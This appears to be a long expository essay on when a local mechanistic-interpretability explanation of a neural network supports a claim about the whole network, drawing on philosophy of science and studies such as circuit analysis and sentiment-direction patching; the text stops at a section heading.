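# When a local explanation of a neural network supports a claim about the whole network

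## What it means to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of examples are good enough. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, so researchers have to find it afterwards. The field that looks for it inside the network is called mechanistic interpretability.

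Anyone with a copy of a neural network can inspect every weight, compute the output for any input, and change any intermediate value to see what happens. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to the position of a physicist who knows every particle in the universe and can move any atom at will. Such a physicist might still be unable to say why it rains. An explanation of a network therefore has to be something other than a complete record of its arithmetic. In practice, it usually covers only one output, or the outputs on one narrow family of inputs. Whether such an explanation supports a claim about the whole network depends a good deal on what "explain" and "local" mean, and people use both words in several ways.

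### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

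Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. A head takes as input the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes the four matrices a head uses. Two produce "queries" and "keys", and the match between a query at one position and a key at another determines how much weight the second position receives. A third produces "values", which the head combines using those weights, and a fourth turns the result into the head's output.

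Components do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. The running total is the residual stream, and it is the only channel between layers. Its state after any layer, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, is the starting vector plus everything that the components have added so far. For a network whose layers each have $C$ heads and one MLP, the state after layer $n$ is

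$$s_n = s_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(m_k + \sum_{j=1}^{C} a_{k,j}\Big)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{k,j}$ is what the $j$-th head of layer $k$ added, and $m_k$ is what that layer's MLP added. Any such vector inside the network, at a given layer and position, is an activation.

A network scores a candidate token by multiplying the final vector by a column of numbers specific to that token (the "unembedding"). In a one-layer network with attention heads only, the final vector is a sum, so the score splits exactly into one term per head plus a term for the starting vector. One could rank these terms and call the ranking an explanation. But in a deeper network, what a late head adds depends nonlinearly on what every earlier component added, so removing an early term also changes the later ones. Real networks also rescale the vectors between steps, a complication that *From Approximation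 to Emergence* (2026) mentions when it calls the additive picture schematic but still useful.

Five research tools come up often, and one prompt can introduce them all. Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a bag to", a good language model gives "Mary" the highest score as the next word.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as which name occurred twice, from an activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains the information, but the network may not use it.

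A *sparse feature* comes from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each direction stands for one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes heads and MLPs, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about variables that the original network uses.

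Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a *circuit* as a minimal subgraph of the network responsible for a given task. What counts as a node varies. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the first circuits connected features, while later work has mostly connected whole heads and MLPs, which are coarser units.

*Activation patching* runs the network three times: once on the original prompt, once on an altered prompt (say, with the second "John" changed to "Mary"), and once with an activation copied from one of these runs into the other. The shift in the output measures how much that activation matters to the difference between the two prompts.

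The *Jacobian* is a table of slopes that describes the effect of small changes around one input. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of one vector changes as the $j$-th number of an earlier vector changes, with the earlier vector's other numbers held fixed.

### Four accounts of explanation

A flagpole is ten metres high, and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Why is the pole's shadow ten metres long?

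Carl Hempel's account of explanation dominated the subject in the middle of the twentieth century. On his account, we explain the length of the pole's shadow by deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. Light travels in straight lines, so the length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which gives ten metres. The explanation shows that the shadow was to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a problem with this account. The same law and angle also let us deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. That deduction is just as valid, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres high.

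Half of Hempel's standard, the deduction, is far too easy to meet for a network, because the input, the weights and the rules of arithmetic entail the output, and running the network is the deduction. Researchers mostly lack the other half, the law. Hempel contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which may be true but only by accident. Suppose a researcher finds that on every one of 500 prompts a certain head copies the name that occurs once. That could be a fact about the network, or it could be an accident of which 500 prompts the researcher happened to write. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi count the appeal to general principles as a virtue of an explanation and rate circuit research poorly on it, since there are often no principles saying which circuits to expect in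 a network or how they relate across contexts. Requiring strict laws is probably too much, though, since biologists explain things with Mendel's law of segregation even though it has exceptions.

Wesley Salmon first tried to explain events by listing the factors that change their probability. He gave this up as insufficient because different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics, which also matters for probes. If B causes both A and C, the pattern of correlations is the same as if A caused B and B caused C. In his later account, an explanation traces the physical processes that lead up to an event. A process is causal if it can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff through the air. To explain a pole's shadow, we trace sunlight from the sun to the pole, which blocks part of it and leaves the ground behind dark. The shadow cannot explain the pole, because a shadow cannot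 carry a mark. If you briefly distort the edge of a moving shadow, the distortion does not travel on with it.

Salmon's account gives no way to tell which features of a process matter. The paint on the flagpole is part of the process, since it absorbs and reflects light, but it has nothing to do with the shadow's length. Christopher Hitchcock made this objection with a billiard ball that carries both momentum and a chalk mark into a collision. The objection is stronger for a transformer, where almost every component adds something to the residual stream on every run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reasonably require any mechanistic explanation of a network to give a continuous causal chain from input to output, but a trace of everything would meet that requirement and teach us very little. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas in a container, someone who followed each of $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules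 to the final pressure would still have left out that a vast number of other trajectories lead to the same pressure.

Philip Kitcher located explanation in economy. Science explains by deriving many facts from a few strict patterns of argument, used again and again. The pattern that gives the length of the flagpole's shadow also gives the shadows of trees, towers and the moon. And Kitcher had an answer to the backward deduction. We already explain the dimensions of things by how they came into being and what happened to them since, and this covers poles, mountains and stars. To add a second pattern that derives dimensions from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and to put it in place of the first would lose all the objects without suitable shadows. (The answer does not work everywhere. In Newtonian mechanics one can derive the planets' present motions from their future positions as economically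 as the other way round, yet we take only the derivation from present to future to explain.)

A network explanation that met Kitcher's standard would use the same few parts to account for many behaviours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put a number on a related idea, which they call co-explanation. For observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an explanation $E$ it is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

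or how much more probable the explanation makes the observations together than one would get by multiplying their separate probabilities. A bundle of unrelated explanations, one per prompt, scores zero if it treats the observations as independent. Awkwardly, so does a perfect explanation that gives every observation probability one, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then equal. The formula suits explanations that leave some uncertainty, and a network's outputs, given its input, leave none. As to practice, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit studies mostly treat each task alone. Their counterexample is the induction head, a kind of attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. There is evidence that networks reuse these heads across many tasks.

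James Woodward bases his account of explanation on experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he requires an explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions by showing how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it cites. An intervention is a manipulation that affects the outcome only through the factor in question. Sawing two metres off the ten-metre pole shortens its shadow to eight metres. Repainting the pole doesn't change the shadow, so the paint is irrelevant. Shortening the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole ten metres high, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. This test deals with both the direction problem and the relevance problem. It requires no laws, only a relation that continues to hold under some range of changes, a property philosophers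 call invariance.

Networks suit Woodward's account unusually well. A researcher can intervene on any activation exactly, and repeat the experiment without noise, which no biologist can do with a cell. Activation patching is an experiment of this kind. An explanation of the "Mary" output should say what the scores would be if the second sentence began with "Mary" instead, or if a given head's output came from another prompt. There is a catch, though. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have objected that on this account the most detailed explanation always wins, since it answers the most questions. For a network, the most detailed explanation is the full set of weights. It answers every such question correctly and is exactly the thing that needs explaining. So Woodward's test needs a companion requirement of simplicity, which the formal definitions below supply. (The philosophers who write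 about mechanisms add requirements on the parts and their organisation.)

The four accounts also differ on whether an explanation of a single output can stand alone. Salmon's allows it, since one can trace the causes of one event and stop. Kitcher's hardly does, because an argument counts as explanatory through its use in other cases. Hempel's requires a law among the premises, so even the smallest explanation includes a general claim. On Woodward's account, an explanation of one output also covers the cases that the interventions produce, but how many is an open question each time. Woodward's account seems the right one for networks, if only because experiments can then test whether a local explanation supports a wider claim.

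### Three things "local" can mean

Researchers call an explanation local when it holds near one input, holds on one set of prompts, or concerns one part of the network. These meanings are easy to confuse. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for instance, use "scope" in one place for the contrast between single predictions and overall behaviour, and in another for how much of the network a study examines. A toy network is enough to show that these are separate questions.

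Let the input be a single number $x$. The network has two units. The first outputs $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The second outputs $-x$ if $x$ is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, which gives the absolute value of $x$. For example, inputs of 3 and −3 both give 3.

Around the input 3, the explanation "the output equals the input" is exact from 0 to 6. It fails on the set of inputs {−2, 2}, because it predicts −2 for the input −2, where the output is 2. The explanation "the output is always 2" is correct for both inputs in that set but wrong at 2.1. The description of the first unit above is complete and correct for every input, but it doesn't explain why the input −3 gives the output 3, since the second unit produces all of that output.

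The same three cases appear in studies of real networks under less obvious names. A Jacobian describes the network near one input. A circuit for the "Mary and John" task is typically based on prompts made by filling different names into a few templates, and these prompts can be far apart in input space. A study of a single attention head describes only that head, even if it examines the head on millions of texts. For language, "near" also has to be defined carefully, because tokens are discrete and two different prompts can't be arbitrarily close. A researcher can count how many tokens differ, or can make small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens, although most of the changed vectors don't correspond to any text.

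### Formal definitions

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction between local and global explanations mathematically. The paper uses short lists of logical rules to approximate networks that predict which of two recipes a person will prefer, but its definitions, which build on earlier work by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, are general.

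Let $f$ be the function that the network computes, on a space of inputs $X$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a class of simpler candidate models, such as rule lists or straight lines. For a candidate $T$ and a region $A$ of the input space, $L(T, f, A)$ measures how badly $T$ approximates $f$ on $A$, and $\Omega(T)$ measures how complex $T$ is, for example by counting its rules. Then $T$ is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if it meets two conditions:

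$$L(T,f,A) \le \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T',f,A) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Omega(T) \le \kappa$$

An explanation on a region has an error within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best that any candidate in the class can achieve, and its complexity is below a threshold $\kappa$. A *local explanation* at an input $x^*$ is an explanation on the ball $B_r(x^*)$, which contains every input within distance $r$ of $x^*$. A *global explanation* is an explanation on $X_{\text{rel}}$, the whole region relevant to the task, such as all the inputs on which someone intends to use the network.

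The first condition requires only that an explanation's error be close to the lowest in the class of candidates, and even that lowest error may be large. Fossemò and colleagues describe the condition as low error, which is stronger than what their formula requires. An example is the absolute-value network with relevant inputs from −3 to 3, where the candidates are straight lines and error is measured by the worst case. The best line is the flat one at 1.5. It is off by 1.5 at both ends and in the middle, and it implies that the output does not depend on the input, yet it meets the definition of a global explanation. Requiring $L(T,f,A) \le \delta$ for some stated $\delta$, regardless of how well the other candidates do, would fix this.

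With that repair, whether a global explanation is also a local one depends on the error measure $L$. If $L$ is the worst error in the region, a global explanation is also a local one, to the same tolerance, on every ball inside the region. If $L$ is an average, it may not be, because a rule that is wrong on one input in a thousand has a small average error, and the failures may fill an entire ball. The interpreter also chooses the thresholds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and they add that the interpreter chooses the measure of precision too. An explanation good enough for steering a model's tone might be useless for guaranteeing that the model never does a certain thing.

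The definitions cover two of the three senses of "local". The region $A$ can be a ball around an input for the first sense, or a finite set of prompts for the second. The definitions cannot express the third sense because $L$ compares only outputs. For example, $\sqrt{x^2}$ is a short explanation of the absolute-value network with zero error on every input, so it passes as a global explanation under any thresholds, even though the network contains no square or square root. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They also define a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. They define this standard, too, over a particular distribution of inputs, so an explanation that cites only the first unit meets it on positive numbers.

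## Deciding what would warrant a mechanistic explanation

Suppose a researcher studies the prompt "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a bag to" and reports that one attention head copies the name "Mary" to the end of the text. What would justify that report, and how much would it explain? Biologists and neuroscientists often make similar claims about what a part of a cell or brain does, and philosophers have worked out standards for such claims. These standards also apply to neural networks, with some adjustments.

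### What a claim about one attention head needs

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon, from setup conditions to termination conditions. Entities are the parts, each with a location and a structure. Activities are what the parts do to bring about change. Rabiza (2024) applies this description to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI).

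For the copying head, the entities are the head's four matrices and the vectors at two positions, "Mary" and the final "to". In the activity, the query at "to" matches the key at "Mary", the head adds a vector at "to", and that vector raises the score of "Mary". The process terminates when the unembedding turns the final vector into scores. The setup condition is more troublesome because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, and the head can respond to this difference only if some earlier component has recorded it. Even a careful statement about one head therefore includes work done by other components.

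Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) offers a criterion for deciding whether the head belongs to the mechanism, called mutual manipulability. Under this criterion, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if intervening on the part changes the behaviour and intervening on the behaviour changes what the part does. For example, a neuroscientist might disable a brain region and see whether memory suffers, then set a memory task and see whether the region becomes more active.

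The researcher can replace the head's output with its output from a prompt that has "Sue" in place of "Mary". If the head copies names, the score of "Sue" should rise and that of "Mary" should fall. The researcher can also give the network prompts whose correct answers are other names and check that the head's attention moves to them. Each experiment catches a mistake that the other would miss. A head might attend to the right name while later layers don't use what it adds, in which case replacing its output changes nothing. Another head might add the same vector on every prompt, and later layers might depend on that vector. Removing that head would ruin the answer, even though it has no effect on which name the network chooses.

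The criterion fits networks a little awkwardly, because a researcher can't set a network's behaviour directly without changing its parts. The researcher has to change the prompt, and the change reaches the head before it reaches the output. The second experiment therefore shows only that the head responds to the relevant difference between inputs, which is still enough to exclude the head with the constant output. A bigger limitation is that mutual manipulability requires only *some* intervention that makes a difference. An experiment on one prompt can establish that the head takes part on that prompt, but not what the head does there or whether it takes part on any other prompt. A negative result can also mislead if a second head takes over when the researcher silences the first.

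Craver also separates how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually explanations, which describe the one that does. If the only evidence is a correct answer, "the head copies the name that occurs once" is a how-possibly explanation. The head might instead copy whichever name comes first, or lower the score of "John" and leave "Mary" alone, and either would also put "Mary" on top. The prompt "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a bag to" distinguishes the two copying explanations, because a head that copies the first name would now copy "John". Looking at the two scores separately shows whether the head is only suppressing "John". Few biologists can determine a part's abilities from its structure, but the researcher can do this for the head by passing the vectors for a thousand different names through its value and output matrices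 and checking whether each one raises its own name's score.

The last distinction is between a sketch and a complete description. According to Rabiza, Craver demands that a full mechanistic explanation list every causally relevant part and operation, without gaps or placeholders. "The head moves information about the name" is a sketch because "information about" is a placeholder. The researcher could fill it in by identifying the direction in the residual stream that carries the name and showing how the unembedding reads it. Machamer, Darden and Craver let an explanation stop at components that a field finds unproblematic, which for a transformer could be matrix multiplication. This criterion determines how finely an explanation has to break down the mechanism, but not how many other heads belong in the explanation of this one.

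(One might object that a network is not a mechanism in the first place, because it is a specification of calculations that many kinds of hardware could carry out. Rabiza replies with Gualtiero Piccinini's example of a Turing machine that nobody has built. It has a tape and a processing device, these have functions and an organisation, and together they explain what it computes. The physical details matter in some cases, such as a language model running too slowly on a phone, but hardly for the choice between "Mary" and "John".)

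### Whether there is an explanation to find

All of this assumes that there is a fact about how the network arrives at "Mary". Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that assumption by arguing that a network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have learned regularities in its training data, and that explanations also capture regularities. So they hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the ur-explanation, the idealised account of what the network does on some distribution of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. They admit that it may be ugly, since some networks memorise answers or rely on many faulty rules of thumb.

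They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the network, not the software around it. The copying head can explain why "Mary" got the highest probability. If a chatbot then prints "John" because it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, the head does not explain that choice.

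*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's counterexample is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. An attention head exists by design, but a researcher has to show that the network has an internal representation of "the name that occurs once". For this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activation has to carry information about the property, and the network has to use that information. It must also be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by patching in a different activation, as the "Sue" experiment does.

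A *causal-mechanistic* explanation must describe the steps by which a cause produces its effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but describes no process. Explanations by correlation, purpose or general law also leave out the process, so "this head is for copying names" doesn't qualify unless it also explains how the head copies them.

An explanation is *falsifiable* if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. A researcher who says that the head copies names "when appropriate" has made no such prediction.

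An explanation can pass all four tests and still be false. To judge correctness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on explanatory faithfulness, the layer-by-layer match with the network's activations. Nobody can compare an explanation with the ur-explanation directly, so they need a reason to treat a good match as evidence of truth. They adapt Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. They apply it first to the network, whose success on new inputs would be a miracle if its internal structure did not correspond to structure in the world. They then apply it to the researcher, whose success in predicting the activations at every layer, including under interventions, would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

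The second application is weaker than it looks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two teams apparently succeeded in explaining the same model on the same algorithmic task, but with contradictory mechanisms. At least one of those successes was therefore the kind of coincidence that the argument treats as miraculous. They could fairly answer that the success was not thorough enough, since their argument requires correct predictions at every layer, but then the argument applies only to explanations that have passed much harder tests than most. They concede something close to this in a footnote, where they call the significance levels researchers use in practice "much too weak" for the conclusion. The argument also doesn't seem to establish uniqueness at all, because showing that one explanation is approximately true doesn't rule out others that are too.

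Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people could understand the ur-explanation if they had it "explanatory optimism". In its strong form, humans could understand everything important for a neural network's behaviour, given enough time, good tools and a good explanation. The weak form says "most" instead of "everything". Both forms would be false if networks depended heavily on concepts that no human could grasp, however well someone explained them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the conjecture, though they think interpretability research cannot succeed if the weak form is false. The weak form would not help much with rare failures, because "most" could leave out exactly those.

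### Choosing between explanations

Even a complete trace of the arithmetic is faithful, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use explanatory virtues, properties they consider signs of truth. They take accuracy, precision (ruling out many possible observations) and prior plausibility from Bayesian writers; consistency, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn; being hard to vary from David Deutsch; and the appeal to general laws from Hempel. They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most.

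There are at least three ways to measure the simplicity of an explanation: the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. An explanation that attributes a behavior to a single attention head is simple by the first measure but not by the second if describing what that head does takes forty pages.

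An explanation is hard to vary if small edits would make it worse. The formal version says that the explanation $E$ is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log(\mathrm{Acc}(E)) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the data and $k(E)$ measures its complexity. Suppose the rule "the head attends to the name that occurs once" assigns probability 0.9 to what the researcher observes on prompts where it holds, and 0.1 on prompts where it fails. An exception clause that repairs a failure gains $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. If the clause takes 20 bits to write down, it isn't worth adding for four failures (12.7 bits) but it is for ten (31.7 bits). This is a sensible way to tell an honest correction from an excuse.

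But that formula uses only data the researcher already had. An explanation can be very hard to vary on 500 prompts made from three templates and still be wrong about a fourth. The relevant virtue here is fruitfulness, which is the probability that the explanation gives to data that were not available when the researcher came up with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count both new data from the same source and data that someone sought out to break the explanation. But more prompts about Mary, John and a shop would add little support for a claim about the whole network, while surviving a deliberate search for failures in other kinds of text could add a lot.

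They are more hopeful about compact proofs than about the other methods they compare. In a compact proof, a researcher uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy on a stated distribution. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. They say that as of 2025, nobody knew how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

### Taking a network apart and putting it together

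The virtues help a researcher judge an explanation once it exists. To find one, Rabiza recommends three strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks the behaviour into sub-tasks and the system into parts. For the "Mary" prompt, the sub-tasks might be noticing the repeated name, finding the other name and moving it to the end. Localisation assigns each sub-task to a part. Recomposition builds a working model from the parts to see whether they produce the behaviour together. Rabiza, following William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, calls recomposition optional. It probably shouldn't be if the explanation is going to support a larger claim, because the other two strategies can produce a list of parts without showing that those parts are sufficient for the behaviour.

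The best-known example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues traced it through the first five convolutional layers and about 50,000 parameters. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. The researchers also used artificial images to test a rival explanation, that the neurons recognise a limited set of curved objects, and found that the neurons respond to a curve whatever its colour or fill. One of them then set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the team's explanation of the circuit, and its neurons responded to the same images very similarly to the originals.

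Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this recomposition a severe test, meaning one that the explanation would very probably have failed if it were false. The test is severe for sketches, because a description such as "moves information" doesn't specify what value to give a weight. It is less severe for a rival circuit with a different structure but the same responses, because the researchers compared only responses.

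Kästner and Crook use the example in a larger argument. They say that most work on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods and apply each where it suits someone's needs. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to show which features of an input mattered for one classification. They grant that this can be enough to explain a particular output, but they deny that any number of such results, gathered independently, will reveal how the whole network works. They think that safety requires knowing how the whole network works, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

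The most convincing case for mechanistic explanations is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method like LIME could have correctly highlighted the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it rather than the fruit. The researchers traced the mistake to neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons makes it possible to predict the same mistake for labels and objects that nobody has tried.

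Kästner and Crook want explanations that are "holistic", which they distinguish from "global". A chart of how one input feature affects the output on average is global in the usual sense, because it concerns the whole model, but it doesn't show how the model is organised. They consider whether a holistic explanation is feasible for a model like GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, and answer that researchers need to find patterns, which can recur many times, and don't have to examine each parameter. They also consider the complaint that decades of the same strategies have not explained the brain. They reply that network researchers have complete access to the systems they study, which brain researchers lack. These replies give reasons to try but aren't evidence that the attempt will succeed, and Kästner and Crook claim only "cautious optimism".

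### Whether there is one right way to divide it

All of these authors speak of finding a network's parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct set to find. Their example is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary divides the same activations into more and finer features. The results don't show which dictionary size is right. In the case that Rabiza describes, a team at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and could have chosen fewer for a coarser picture. Many researchers treat feature splitting as a sign that the true features are still undiscovered, but Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no true features. A biologist can study an organism, an organ or a cell, and the mechanism at each level contains the mechanisms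 of the level below. None of these levels is the real one. Likewise, which level of a network matters depends on the researcher's purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

This pluralism conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's unique ur-explanation, but perhaps less than it seems, as they also hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purposes and the precision required. Pluralism can't make rival explanations at the same level compatible. Researchers may be free to describe the copying head as one part, as half of a pair or as a bundle of features, but they can't choose whether it attends to the name that occurs once or to the name that comes first, because those two descriptions predict different results for the same experiment. Behavioural evidence, which Williams and colleagues defend, offers another way to settle such questions. Odd cases and patterns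 of breakdown can be signatures of a particular algorithm, and a prompt with three names might reveal as much about the head as an intervention would.

### Whether a correct explanation of a part is enough

Suppose the head copies the name that occurs once on every "Mary and John" prompt, and interventions confirm this. Does this already explain the network's answers, or does it begin to explain them only after someone has an account of the whole network?

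Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition implies that a local explanation can be mechanistic. They define the aim of mechanistic interpretability for a chosen subset of the data, so an explanation that is faithful on that subset achieves the aim. Other sciences accept local explanations too. Physiologists explain the knee-jerk reflex by a few neurons, without a theory of the brain. Kästner and Crook's own examples, the neurons in CLIP and the curve circuit in InceptionV1, also support this view. Both are parts of a network, and discovering them would have explained nothing if parts explained nothing by themselves. Kästner and Crook's complaint about divide-and-conquer is mostly about methods that describe single outputs without looking inside the network, which are local in a different sense.

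The best reply in defense of the whole is that the word "copies" already depends on the rest of the network. The head adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector means "Mary" only because the unembedding turns it into a high score for that name and no later layer interferes. If a later layer reversed the vector's sign, the same head, with the same weights and attention, would suppress the name. Machamer, Darden and Craver also treat a part's function as its role within the mechanism. So a researcher who knew everything about the head but nothing about the rest of the network could not say what the head does.

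That is correct, but the researcher can deal with it without explaining the whole network. The "Sue" experiment tests the entire path from the head to the output, including the later layers, so if the score of "Sue" rises, those layers have not reversed the sign. The rest of the network has to behave the same way across the prompts in question, but nobody has to understand how it works.

On a different kind of prompt, however, the rest of the network may behave differently. Later layers respond to everything in the residual stream, and in a legal contract or a piece of code they might be unaffected by the head's vector or reverse its effect. A researcher who has studied only this path can't know. So a correct explanation of a part doesn't need an account of the whole, but it holds only on inputs where someone has checked the path to the output. Kästner and Crook are right that this is not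 enough for safety, which depends largely on inputs that nobody has checked. Nobody can therefore assess the claim "this head copies names" until it comes with a list, or at least a description, of the texts on which the head is meant to do so.

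## Stating the claim and the inputs it covers

Researchers often sum up a result in a sentence like "this direction encodes sentiment". A direction is a fixed vector in a network's activation space, and each activation's position along it is a single number. The sentence doesn't specify which texts it covers, what the researchers did to the network or how many exceptions would make it false, so two people could get the same numbers from the same experiment and still disagree about whether it is true.

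For someone else to be able to check a claim, its author has to specify five things:

- the behaviour, meaning which output the explanation predicts and how to measure it
- the domain, meaning the inputs it covers
- the interventions whose effects it has to predict
- the error it is allowed
- the quantifier, meaning whether the error stays within that limit at one input, on average or for every input in the domain

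In symbols, let $f_i(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$ under intervention $i$ (one option is to change nothing), let $E_i(x)$ be the output that the explanation predicts, and let $\ell$ measure the difference between them. For a domain $D$, a set of interventions $I$ and a tolerated error $\delta$, the quantifiers give three different claims:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{at one input } x_0:&\quad \ell\big(f_i(x_0),E_i(x_0)\big)\le\delta \ \text{ for every } i\in I\\
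\text{on average}:&\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\ell\big(f_i(x),E_i(x)\big)\le\delta \ \text{ for every } i\in I\\
\text{for every input}:&\quad \ell\big(f_i(x),E_i(x)\big)\le\delta \ \text{ for every } x\in D \text{ and } i\in I
\end{aligned}$$

The average also needs a distribution $p$, which gives how often each input in the domain comes up.

### Four claims about one direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They wrote template prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is" and used five methods to find directions. One method subtracts the average activation on negative adjectives from the average on positive ones. Another, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction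 to have the largest possible effect on the model's answer.

In their main test, they take two reviews of opposite sentiment, replace one activation's position along the direction with the other's, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and check whether the model's prediction reverses. Under this test, "this direction encodes sentiment" could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

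1. "In the first layer of GPT-2 small, tokens at the two extremes of the direction are positive at one end and negative at the other, at least 75% of the time." A researcher can check this by recording activations and labelling tokens, without changing anything. Tigges and colleagues took the most extreme 0.1% of tokens in a sample of web text and got between 78% and 89%, depending on the method. GPT-4 did the labelling, and they checked it only briefly.

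2. "For this pair of reviews, the exchange reverses pythia-1.4b's verdict." One experiment settles this. It covers far fewer texts than the claim about tokens, but it concerns what the network uses and not just what an observer can read off.

3. "For pairs of one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the exchange reverses the verdict at least 90% of the time." This needs a sample of pairs from that collection. The DAS direction reversed every verdict on the template prompts but only 53.5% of the verdicts on 460 Treebank pairs, so the claim is false.

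4. "For every text whose sentiment affects the model's output, the exchange reverses that effect." No sample can establish this. It would take a proof or a check of every input, while a single failure refutes it, and the Treebank supplied more than 200.

Even the perfect score on the template prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages of reversed verdicts on that test are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that there were 22 pairs. If so, and if the pairs were independent, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, $n$ successes without a failure rule out failure rates above about $3/n$, so excluding a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million inputs. Tigges and colleagues also report the best layer for each test, and choosing the best of many layers tends to inflate the score.

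The claim must also specify what "this direction" refers to. The five methods gave very similar directions in GPT-2 small, and Tigges and colleagues concluded that all were noisy versions of a single one. But in pythia-1.4b, the direction from subtracting averages reversed only 17.4% of the Treebank verdicts, about a third as many as the DAS direction. Perhaps no single direction is enough. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explores whether the differences that remain after removing a shared direction are noise or depend on how a text uses the sentiment. If they depend on usage, a claim about sentiment has to include the usage in its domain.

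### How a relation with limits can explain

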